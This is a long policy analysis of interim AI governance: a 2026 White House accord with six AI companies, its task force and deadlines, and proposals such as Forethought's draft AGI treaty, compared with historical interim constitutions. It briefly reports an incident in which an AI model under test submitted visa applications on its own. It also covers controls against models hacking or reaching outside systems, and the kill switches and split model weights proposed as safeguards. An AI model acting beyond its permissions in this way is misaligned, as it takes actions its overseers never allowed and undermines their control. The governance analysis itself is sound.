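Trump now calls AI in general "super intelligence", a term researchers usually reserve for systems far more capable than people. An executive order issued the same day, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies to adopt the term. Trump also asked Congress to write it into law, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The order concerned terminology, so the day's only safety commitments are those in the accord.

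Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
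3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Trump told reporters the document was "almost like a constitution, in a way". Unlike a constitution, which binds people who never signed it, the accord can't be enforced even against the six companies that signed it.

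### A task force with 120 days

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition.

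Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This is a wider group than the six companies that signed the accord, but consultation does not give any of them a vote.

Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that, before its first official meeting, the task force told companies to disclose any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. The directive followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned, as regulators might, that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate correction, although they had issued no rule that a company could break.

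On 15 October the task force met officially and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Counted from that day, the window closes on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of risk:

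- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses
- "model control and accountability"

The White House said the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Stan. The leaders divided up some practical work. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

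The 120-day limit puts less pressure on the task force than the threat of new elections put on the French and South African assemblies. Clayton and his colleagues all hold other government posts, which they would keep even if they had nothing ready by 12 February.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The September accord contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published a timetable that evening. The table combines the commitments listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) with the security roadmaps reported in The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

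| What each company has committed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a process and timetable for introducing internal controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Draw up roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
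| Try to convene an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

All of this is voluntary, and the accord names no penalty for missing a date. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting by the end of January. Companies must hire an auditor by 31 December, but the accord sets no date for finishing an audit.

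Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, since journalists can ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor, though it will be much harder for them to learn whether the controls work.

Each company also sets its own minimum standards. Suppose one company's standard requires staff to shut down a test within ten minutes if a model reaches an outside system, while another's requires staff to read the logs once a week. Both companies would meet the January deadline, and an auditor could truthfully report that each was following its own standard, even if a model at the second company had had access to an outside system for six days before staff read the logs.

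### Who holds which power

The executive can call the companies together, ask for dates and publish them. It can also make binding rules where an existing statute gives an agency that power. But an executive order cannot by itself create a general duty for private companies to test their models, because that needs authority from Congress. The task force therefore lacks the fallback the European Commission had, which was the power to impose common rules if the EU code failed.

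The companies hold most of the drafting power for now. They write the first standards and hire the auditors, who report to a committee of each company's own board. Financial auditing in the United States also involves an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but the auditor checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write.

This creates a risk of self-dealing. A company can choose a standard it already meets, or one that costs its rivals more. It may also avoid any standard that could delay a profitable release. The task force could object, but it has no formal power to reject a draft.

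Letting the companies write the first draft is still defensible. They know their models better than any agency does, and a federal agency could hardly write and adopt a technical rule in the eight weeks between the December meeting and the end of January. They also have some reason to take the job seriously, because another break-in could drive away customers and bring much stricter laws. But none of these reasons justifies letting the draft stand without outside approval.

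The executive is not entirely independent of the companies either. According to The Straits Times, AI executives and investors made some of the biggest individual gifts in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, and Brockman attended the September meeting. The donations don't prove that the companies bought a lenient accord, and the administration had opposed new AI rules in any case. But the donations make it harder to treat the task force as a neutral check on what the companies write.

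Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Other coverage of the meeting does not mention this. If Faisal is right, the companies could agree on a common position before the government hears from any of them separately.

### Should the accord have legal force?

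The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. The companies committed to the measures whether or not that happens.

Trump has shown little interest in an AI law. He called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred to work with the companies rather than regulate them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu reads this as Sacks treating the job as done.

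The executives who signed described the accord differently. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed that the companies had agreed to develop "robust internal controls". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said safety was how companies earned trust. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters the accord was only "a start". A company that expects to spend heavily on safety has a commercial reason to want a law, since a law would make its competitors spend too.

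Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December timetable addressed the complaint that the accord had no dates, but not Wheeler's objection, because the companies still decide what the standards contain.

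Some legal force could come from existing laws. On the day of the December meeting, the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors who review compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Officials highlighted controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Such guidance creates no new offence, but when prosecutors are already considering a case, a sound compliance programme can earn a company more lenient treatment. A company that ignored its own safety standard might find it harder to claim that its programme was sound.

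The FTC offers another possible route because it can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. If a company advertised a safety standard and then ignored it, the FTC might try the same argument. That argument would work better for public promises than for internal standards that customers never see, and it gives companies a reason to promise little.

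### What the next Congress could do

The Congress that convenes in January 2027 can adopt the companies' standards, replace them or leave them alone. Democrats won control of both houses in November, but Trump can veto bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. A law that goes well beyond the accord would therefore need his agreement or many Republican votes.

Congress could adopt the accord in two ways. It could make the four layers compulsory, so that every frontier developer needed an outside auditor and a board committee, and then tell an agency to write the standards that auditors apply. Or it could make the standards that the companies finish in January the legal minimum. The second course would be quicker, but it would turn the companies' first drafts into law. Members of Congress with little technical staff may be tempted to pass a finished text, as Bangladesh's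 parliament did with most of the ordinances.

Congress could also replace the accord with its own rules. A statute could cover Microsoft, Amazon and any other company that did not sign, set penalties, and give a regulator the right to see the audits. This would take longer. By the time a bill reached a vote, the six companies would have trained teams and hired auditors to work with their own standards, and could argue that changing course would be expensive and disruptive. Legislators would find this argument harder to dismiss because some of it would be true.

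The order of events favours the companies. Their standards are due four weeks after the new Congress first meets, and the task force's window closes less than two weeks later. Ginsburg and colleagues suspected that early actors have disproportionate influence in constitution-making, and the same may be true here. Congress could reduce the companies' advantage by holding hearings in January, before the standards are final, and by asking the companies to publish their drafts. It could also commission a rival draft from people who do not work for the companies.

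The easiest choice for Congress would be to ignore the accord, because no rule forces it to decide. Bangladesh's 30-day rule pushed its parliament to take a position on most of the ordinances. The American commitments can continue or end without a vote. A company could weaken its standard in March, or stop following it, and the accord would give no court grounds to punish it.

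## Proposals for an interim authority over advanced AI

The White House accord leaves the first draft of its standards to the six companies that signed it. Others have proposed giving such work to a group of governments, an assembly of delegates or civil society organisations. Nobody has carried out these plans, and most are short, but they are specific enough to compare with the earlier cases, especially on who would have votes and how the interim period would end.

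### An interim treaty to build AGI

The most detailed design is a plain-English draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The treaty would create an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, named after the satellite body. This organisation would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

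The treaty would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later as an ordinary member, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier.

Members would also need the organisation's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, and would have to train it under oversight to check that it could not automate much of AI research. The organisation could change this limit as the technology changed, which is the closest thing in the treaty to a power of decree. Non-members that respected the limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing" and would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI against their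 sovereignty. Members would end all AI-related trade with other non-members.

All this is explicitly interim, and "definitive arrangements" must follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. Without the fixed year, the members could wait indefinitely for a condition to be met, as the test ban commission has done since 1996.

The five-year period could still start late. Forethought acknowledges that its definition of AGI is much stricter than some others. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AI had met it, but the draft has no rule on who would appoint the committee. A government that liked its interim share of the votes could argue that the five years had not begun because people still did some job, such as plumbing, more cheaply than AI.

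### The case for waiting, and the case against

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives the reason for putting off the permanent rules. If the first AGI project might become a world government in practice, somebody has to design that government, which is very hard. People would do this much better after thinking about it for longer and with help from AGI or even more capable systems.

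Waiting would also limit a problem with fixed vote shares. Forethought wants each country's share to be fixed so that a country can't gain votes by increasing its population very quickly, which advanced technology might make possible, perhaps through digital citizens. Fixed shares could become badly out of proportion over time, but that is easier to accept if they are temporary.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) offers an argument against waiting: some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. Both value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 to 10 units is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

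If a country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, an even chance of ending up with 1 unit or 10,000 is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is two of the four tenfold steps from 1 to 10,000. If the two countries agreed in advance to split the resources evenly, each would get 5,000, so both should much prefer the deal. By the same calculation, an even split stays attractive to both until one of them has a better than 92 per cent chance of winning. Above that threshold, the likely winner does better by refusing.

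The example leaves out enforcement, which Forethought concedes is the main difficulty, since a country that found itself winning would have a strong reason to break its promise. But the example does show a risk in the draft treaty's timetable. By the time the members negotiate the definitive arrangements, designers may know more about institutions, but one member might also know that it no longer needs the others. It would be safer to settle the division of power early and leave the details of the institutions until later.

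### The voting arithmetic

The draft treaty allocates votes by ownership share. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would be for countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could buy non-voting shares.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority. They include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting the values developers may give it, deciding when to release a model, and amending the treaty.

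If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 points of equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent. This is just over two-thirds, so the United States could take every major decision alone. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23 per cent.

| Part of the 23 per cent held by countries | Points that carry votes | American share of the votes | Extra points the United States needs for two-thirds |
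|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 67.5 per cent | None |
| 1 point | 78 | 66.7 per cent | None |
| 10 points | 87 | 59.8 per cent | 6 |
| All 23 points | 100 | 52.0 per cent | 14.7 |

The United States would lose this power once other countries had bought more than one point. But it could use the power before then, for example to delete the 2045 deadline or stop selling shares to countries. Even if countries bought every share on offer, the other members would together hold only 48 per cent and could not pass anything without American support.

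The table assumes that the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes. It may not, because Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If non-members held all of that equity and could not vote with it, the American share of the vote would start at 52 out of 67, or 77.6 per cent. Other countries would then have to buy more than 11 points before the United States needed anyone's support.

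In Forethought's summary of the proposal, a major decision would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits this condition. With nine founders, two-thirds is six, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others. The omission is probably an oversight, since the summary presents the rule as a meaningful constraint on American power. But governments would sign only the treaty, and without this condition it might not constrain the United States at all in its first years.

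Intelsat's founders prevented the largest member from passing important decisions alone by setting the threshold for them 12.5 percentage points above that member's share of the vote. Under the same rule, if the largest member held 67.5 per cent of the votes, an important decision would need 80 per cent to pass.

The summary also includes two physical safeguards that are missing from the treaty text. Leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the project's data centres. The founders would also encrypt the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and divide them so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards might matter more than the votes, because half the computing power would be on American soil and a government could seize it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* accepts in a footnote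 that the United States might refuse the kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

### What happens if the deadline passes

The draft treaty has no rule for what happens if there is no agreement by 2045. Presumably the interim arrangement would continue and the United States would keep its majority. The treaty also has no rule on who would write the definitive text, when talks would begin or who would ratify the result. Intelsat's founders had settled when talks would begin, but their permanent terms still took effect three years late.

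Forethought also puts treaty amendments in the same category as decisions about releasing a model, so any group of members that could approve one could approve the other. By contrast, in a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the technical secretariat could change definitions and methods with the support of a majority of an executive council, but changing the purpose of an article or the voting rules would require a formal amendment. This would let the authority keep up with the technology without letting it rewrite its own mandate.

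Some researchers would rather have an authority that stops work on the most dangerous AI than one that builds it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until developers could proceed without catastrophic risks. This condition suits the purpose better than a fixed end date, because the technology may still be dangerous when that date arrives. But somebody has to judge when the risk has passed, and a country that expected to win a renewed race would have reason to say so too early.

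The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that democracies weaken their claim to make rules when they exclude other countries from the process. The article criticises a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but its objection applies equally to a treaty with nine founders.

Forethought replies partly that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding a dictatorship. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. This is a weak defence, because it makes leaving out more than seven billion people look like a small matter. Its better defence is that the United States probably would not join a project in which it had less control. Forethought calls the small founding group unjust to most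 of the world's population and defends it only as possibly the best feasible option.

Forethought published the treaty as unfinished work that it does not plan to continue. In a footnote, the author reports becoming more hesitant about an international project since first writing the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

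### A convention that lasts one month

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also includes a plan for a much shorter-lived interim body. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once AI crossed an agreed threshold. During the pause, it would host a convention to write treaties for the period ahead.

The threshold is meant to mark the start of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. A panel of experts would decide when the explosion had begun, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. Ideally the panel would act before AI became seriously dangerous and while other countries still had some leverage over the leading country. But it should not act so early that politicians could dismiss the problem as distant, or that delegates had no good AI systems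 to help them think.

Countries that verifiably paused their own AI development and did not try to steal model weights could send delegates, though the United States would probably still make the final decisions. The delegates would discuss issues including new weapons, ownership of resources in space, the rights of digital beings, limits on further AI development, and ways to protect democracy once armies and police forces no longer needed people.

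One month is very little time for the convention. National constitutions have taken 16 months on average, and they mostly concerned one country with existing institutions. According to the plan, much of the work on a constitution often takes place before the convention meets. If governments knew a convention was coming, officials and think tanks would have a reason to prepare drafts. The delegates could also extend the pause if they needed longer.

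The author argues that even the leading country would have reason to stop, because a pause would make theft, sabotage of the chip supply and military attack less likely, and because leaders already in power have reason to fear sudden change. This might persuade a government with a comfortable lead. The author concedes that a month could be too much to ask of a country only a few months ahead, and that rivals would have an extra month to try to steal its models.

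If the United States was about to become far more powerful than every other country, it is hard to explain why it would obey the treaties afterwards. The author suggests that it might keep its word anyway, which relies on goodwill. Alternatively, the treaties could move later development into an international project with its own means of enforcement, but the delegates would then have to design something like Intelsat for AGI within the month. Forethought considers it unclear whether enforcement would work.

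Governments could instead write the rules now. The author regards this as the most compelling alternative but thinks people will understand the problems better, and take them more seriously, when the change is close. The two approaches can be combined. Rules written now would also cover the possibility that AI causes serious harm more gradually, without ever crossing the threshold.

The end of the pause would be a default rule, though the plan does not present it as one. If the delegates agreed on nothing, the United States could resume development, so it would have the least to lose from failure and the most power to refuse a compromise. Keeping the pause in place until they agreed would instead favor countries that were behind, which could prolong the talks to catch up.

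### An assembly modelled on Philadelphia

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, wants a larger group of states to write the rules. His Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is named after a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) argued that ordinary treaty talks would fail too. Guerreschi also thought that the United States and China should not write the treaty by themselves, because other states would refuse to obey strict bans they had no part in making. He called for an intergovernmental constituent assembly, modelled on the American convention of 1787, that would give powerful states more say.

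His earlier Harnessing AI Risk Initiative worked out some of the details in 2024. Votes would depend mainly on population and economic output. The influence of output would fall to zero as nearly everyone in the participating states became literate and gained internet access. Citizens would directly elect 20 per cent of the delegates, and a random draw would choose another 5 per cent. The treaty would create an organisation to ban dangerous AI, run a public AI laboratory costing at least $15 billion, and certify secure computer systems.

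The United States would find these weights hard to accept. It has about a quarter of the world's economic output but only about 4 per cent of the world's population. If every state joined and the two measures counted equally at first, its share of the votes would fall from roughly 15 per cent to 4 per cent. China, with about 17 per cent of both output and population, would have more votes than the United States throughout. Under Forethought's treaty, the United States would always have at least 52 per cent of the votes.

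The plan deals with the two countries' rivalry by suspending the membership of whichever joins first until the other joins. This would stop either from dominating the assembly while the other was absent. But either could also keep the other out by not joining, so the assembly might have to write an AI treaty without the countries where most frontier companies are based.

*Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* says the process could begin with as few as seven states, and that private AI laboratories could be among the first to join. Early members would agree on the initial rules for the assembly and receive temporary economic and political advantages. Some reward for joining early is sensible, but this arrangement would let companies help choose the procedure for writing rules that would later bind them.

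### What the delegates of 1787 had in common

The Philadelphia delegates were trying to strengthen an existing union. Their states belonged to a confederation with a common Congress, had recently fought a war on the same side, and mostly shared a language and a legal tradition. Each state had an elected legislature. Even so, small states and slave states won large concessions by threatening to leave.

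The states that would have to agree on an AI treaty have much less in common. The Streit Council's *Why Federalism* (2025) points out that proposals for a federal union usually assume that every member accepts competition between political parties, which China does not. This is an immediate problem for the assembly, whose directly elected delegates would have to win the same kind of election everywhere. The Chinese government does not hold competitive elections for its own legislature, so it is unlikely to hold one for delegates to an AI assembly.

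A state that rejected the US Constitution in 1787 risked becoming a small country beside a much larger and richer union, but the United States or China could stay outside an AI treaty and keep its companies, chips and models. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* proposes that the charter become binding when 65 per cent of participating states have ratified it, slightly less than the nine out of thirteen required in 1787. If 20 states took part, 13 could bring it into force. But if those 13 included neither the United States nor China, the charter would not cover most frontier development.

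The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative also describes the American constitution as needing the approval of state legislatures. The delegates in fact bypassed the legislatures, which stood to lose power. A strong AI treaty would also take power from national governments and parliaments. An organiser copying the 1787 process faithfully would have to bypass them, and very few governments would allow that.

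The ratification rule is still worth copying, because it stopped one or two states from blocking everyone else. The test ban treaty has not entered into force because it needs ratification by all 44 named states. But a lower threshold works only if the states that ratify can achieve something without the rest. Thirteen countries could share safety research or set common conditions for selling AI in their markets, but they could not halt a training run in California or Beijing.

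In 2026 Guerreschi wrote that a treaty was "in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has made what it calls a "strategic pivot" from approaching many states to persuading about a dozen people who might influence Trump. It spends about $7,500 a month, so it probably could not have pursued both strategies. In September it held a round table in Washington, which it has turned into private consultations on a treaty led by the United States and China. Guerreschi still wants a better way of making treaties than the usual one. But if Trump and Xi settle the main terms before an assembly meets, the other states will have little left to decide, which is what he warned against in 2025.

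### Civil society as the founder

All these plans need governments to cooperate, and some also involve AI companies. Stanger (2026) argues in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that civil society should found the new institutions, because only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful.

Stanger's main evidence against leaving the job to companies is Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company established in 2020 to review its decisions about content and funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting the board. Stanger concludes that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. The same could happen to the board committees in the White House accord. She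 once thought universities could do the founding, but they have come to depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits. She would now use them only for technical advice.

Stanger would start with public libraries, which communities already trust and govern locally. Each could host a small AI system trained on local records, with a board to set its purpose and limits. In her example, a county historical society gives its system a three-year charter. The archive remains when the charter ends, but the system shuts down unless the board votes to renew it. The CPA's orders in Iraq, by contrast, continued until somebody repealed them.

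A founding group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, which Stanger thinks philanthropy could pay. That would be a large increase on past giving. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) estimates that private American foundations gave just over $300 million to AI programmes of all kinds from 2018 to 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. Relying on a few large donors would also raise the question of independence again, particularly if they made their money in technology.

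The bigger difficulty is that a federation of libraries could decide how its own systems worked but would have no authority to forbid a company to train a dangerous model. Stanger wants people to prove who and where they are before they use the most dangerous AI capabilities, and only a government could impose that on companies that refused. Her own example from Taiwan depended on the state. In 2024, a ministry convened 447 citizens to discuss how platforms should deal with fraudulent deepfake advertisements. Nearly nine in ten supported making platforms detect and label AI-generated content, but the citizens' ideas became binding only through anti-fraud legislation.

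Harris and Deb propose a more modest role for civil society money. They want foundations to pay for an interim institution without waiting for governments to agree on a permanent one. It would bring together governments that were writing incompatible rules, gather legal and technical experts, and publish what it learned about governing AI. This work could begin without a treaty because it doesn't require the power to give orders. The institution could also draft rules before the companies' own standards became the only text available to legislators, though a legislature or a group of states would still have to adopt them.

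## What the cases share, and a charter for an interim AI authority

The table below applies the six questions from the first section to each case. For the EU, China and the United States, the columns on drafters, deadlines and ratification describe the stopgap text itself.

| Case | Mandate | Limit on interim rules | Drafters | Deadline and default | Who ratifies | Fate of interim rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
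| France, 1944–46 | De Gaulle's movement, then voters | Few until voters elected an assembly | Elected assembly, also the parliament | Seven months; new assembly | Voters | Some still in force |
| South Africa, 1993–97 | Unelected negotiators, then voters | Bill of rights and courts | Elected parliament, within 34 principles | Two years; new election, lower majority | Constitutional Court | Permanent constitution replaced the interim one in 1997 |
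| Iraq, 2003–06 | Occupying powers | Law of occupation, which no court enforced | Elected assembly and party leaders | August 2005; new assembly, but members moved the date | Voters, with a veto for any three provinces | In force until repealed |
| Nepal, 2008–15 | Peace deal, then voters | Interim constitution | Elected assembly, also the parliament | Two years, extended four times; no default | The assembly itself | Permanent constitution replaced the interim one in 2015 |
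| Bangladesh, 2024–26 | Uprising, with a court's opinion | Ordinances lapse unless parliament passes them | Commissions and parties, then a council that never met | 180 working days; no default | Voters, in a single question | Parliament kept 113 of 133 |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Founding states | Extra votes for major decisions | Conference of members | Target of 1970; interim terms continue | Two-thirds of members | Permanent agreement replaced them in 1973 |
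| Test ban commission, since 1996 | Treaty's signatories | No power to give orders | Negotiators who had already finished | No date; commission continues | 44 named states | Still provisional |
| EU code of practice | AI Act | Cannot change the Act | 13 independent experts | May 2025; Commission could impose rules | AI Office and member states | In use until a standard exists |
| China's Interim Measures | Existing statutes | Higher laws | Seven agencies | None | The agencies themselves | In force |
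| US accord | President and six companies | No binding rules | Each company | January 2027; no default | Nobody | Undecided |
| Forethought's draft treaty | Nine founding states | Two-thirds vote for major decisions | Not settled | 2045 at the latest; no default | Not settled | Never adopted |

Drafters mostly finished on time when they would have lost their seats or influence by missing the deadline, as in France, South Africa and (two months late) the EU. Iraq was an exception because its assembly moved the date. Intelsat's members reached agreement without any such penalty, since most of them wanted new terms and the United States could give way without serious loss. More broadly, Zulueta-Fülscher found that about a fifth of the deadlines in interim constitutions since 1990 expired. But all of the five countries she names except Nepal were at war or soon returned to it, so fighting may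 explain the failures better than weak rules do.

Interim rules often survived whether or not anyone had to vote to keep them. Bangladesh's parliament had to pass the interim ordinances for them to remain law, and it passed most of them. Iraq's continuity clauses kept orders in force for years without a vote. Successors were much less willing to keep rules that limited their own power, such as Bangladesh's council for appointing judges.

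Outside approval mattered when the outsiders could refuse it. French voters and South African judges each rejected a first draft constitution, and the second draft was different. But approval doesn't make anyone carry out the result, as Bangladesh's reformers discovered, and a treaty that needs too many approvals may never take effect. Eleven hand-picked cases can't prove general laws, but they suggest which clauses a charter for an interim AI authority should contain.

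### The mandate and its limits

The authority could get its powers from an executive order, an agreement with AI companies, a statute or a treaty. An executive order is the quickest, but a president can easily leave it vague. Trump did not say what powers his task force would have when he announced it in October 2026, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). An agreement with companies draws on their knowledge but binds only those that sign.

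A short statute is probably the best choice for a national authority, because the legislature can correct it later, as the EU's did in 2026. An international authority would need a treaty that each member state approves in its usual way. This would make it harder for a later government to argue, as Bangladesh's did, that the interim body had acted without legal authority.

The negotiations should include more than the likely winners. Zulueta-Fülscher advises bringing in every politically important group, because those left out may try to wreck the process. For a treaty, that means including states without frontier AI companies as well as those that host them.

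The next clause should list the subjects on which the authority may make rules. Zulueta-Fülscher recommends limiting an interim constitution to what is needed to bind the parties, because few people take part in writing it. But she warns that a very thin text may not restrain the interim government enough. A charter can address both concerns with two lists.

The authority could make rules on incident reports, testing before release, the security of model weights, and licences for large training runs. It could not grant immunity from lawsuits, divide future profits, fix states' permanent voting shares or appoint anyone to a post that outlasts its own mandate. Iraq's contractor immunity and its hard-to-remove regulators are the main reasons for these exclusions.

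Some decisions within the permitted subjects would still bind the successor, because nobody can undo them. A later regulator can withdraw a company's licence to train a model, but it can't recall the model once the company has published its weights. Permission to publish the weights of a very capable model should therefore need a larger majority, or wait for the permanent law. Some lasting measures should still be allowed. France's social security system was also hard to reverse, but the main parties already wanted it.

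### Drafters and their later careers

Legislators may want the authority to write the permanent law because it will know the most about how the interim rules work. But it would also have the most to gain from a law that made it powerful, and the statistics on executive-led constitutions give some reason to worry that it would write one. A legislative committee that includes rival parties is a reasonable choice for drafting a national law, as is a conference of states for a treaty. A specially chosen assembly would have more time, but Partlett's evidence counts against using one wherever a single leader could control who is chosen.

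The authority and the companies should give evidence in public but have no vote on the text and no control over the final edit. Ginsburg and colleagues describe how Nigeria's ruling military council reserved the final editing of a constitution for itself and struck out a provision that would have made taking part in a coup a punishable offence.

Drafters also need their own technical staff. Elster points out that members of a large assembly have little reason to inform themselves, since each has only a small effect on the result. He favours paying a separate staff to establish the facts. For an AI law, such a staff would also make the drafters less dependent on the companies they plan to regulate.

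The charter should bar commissioners and drafters from later jobs at both the permanent regulator and frontier companies. They might hope to work at either, so the bar would remove one motive for writing a generous law. The French rule of 1791 covered only seats in the next legislature. The charter should include the bar before anyone accepts an appointment, whereas the French assembly announced its rule after its members had taken their seats.

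Two years seems long enough to weaken the motive without ending a career, though the right length isn't clear from the cases. The authority could pay people a salary during that time, since otherwise only the wealthy could easily afford to serve. The charter should exempt ordinary staff, because a new AI regulator would need experienced testers and lawyers.

Elster mentions that drafters could also be made impartial by having the constitution take effect some years later, so that they can't tell how it will affect them personally. He admits this is unrealistic. It would suit AI even less, because the rules might be out of date before they took effect.

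### Principles and a court to check them

A charter can set principles for the permanent law. It can let a court enforce them, as in South Africa, or leave the members to respect them, as Intelsat's founders did. Without such principles, the drafters could write whatever they chose. That is more democratic if voters elected the drafters, but it gives smaller parties and states less reason to join.

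The principles should be few and broad. An AI charter might require that:

- independent testers examine the most capable models before release
- no company choose its own examiner
- companies and people harmed by AI can appeal to a court
- the legislature can amend the law by its normal procedure.

The list should leave out technical details such as the amount of computing power that triggers a licence. A figure that a few negotiators agreed on in the first months would constrain the drafters, as the principle on provincial powers did in South Africa.

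For a national law, the highest court could certify the text. For a treaty, the founding states could appoint a panel of judges before drafting begins. Zulueta-Fülscher writes that courts make good guarantors where people trust them, but elsewhere may be ineffective or become too political. The principles should be ones a judge can check by reading the text, such as a right of appeal, because judges can't easily decide whether a law will make AI safe. The charter should also give drafters three months to correct a text that the judges reject, a rule that South Africa's assembly added shortly before its deadline.

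### The deadline and one extension

A charter can end the authority's mandate on a set date, when a condition is met, or whichever comes first. A condition such as "until AI is safe" could keep the authority in office for as long as anyone disputed that AI was safe. The test ban commission's condition has still not been met after 30 years.

Two years is a reasonable limit. South Africa's assembly needed all of its two years, though most constitutions have taken less. Interim constitutions lasted longer, 3.5 years on average in Zulueta-Fülscher's data, not counting those still in force. But most of those countries had been through a war, and a long mandate has a drawback. The legal scholar Gersen argues in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that people affected by a law with a distant expiry date can be expected to behave as if it were permanent until the date comes near.

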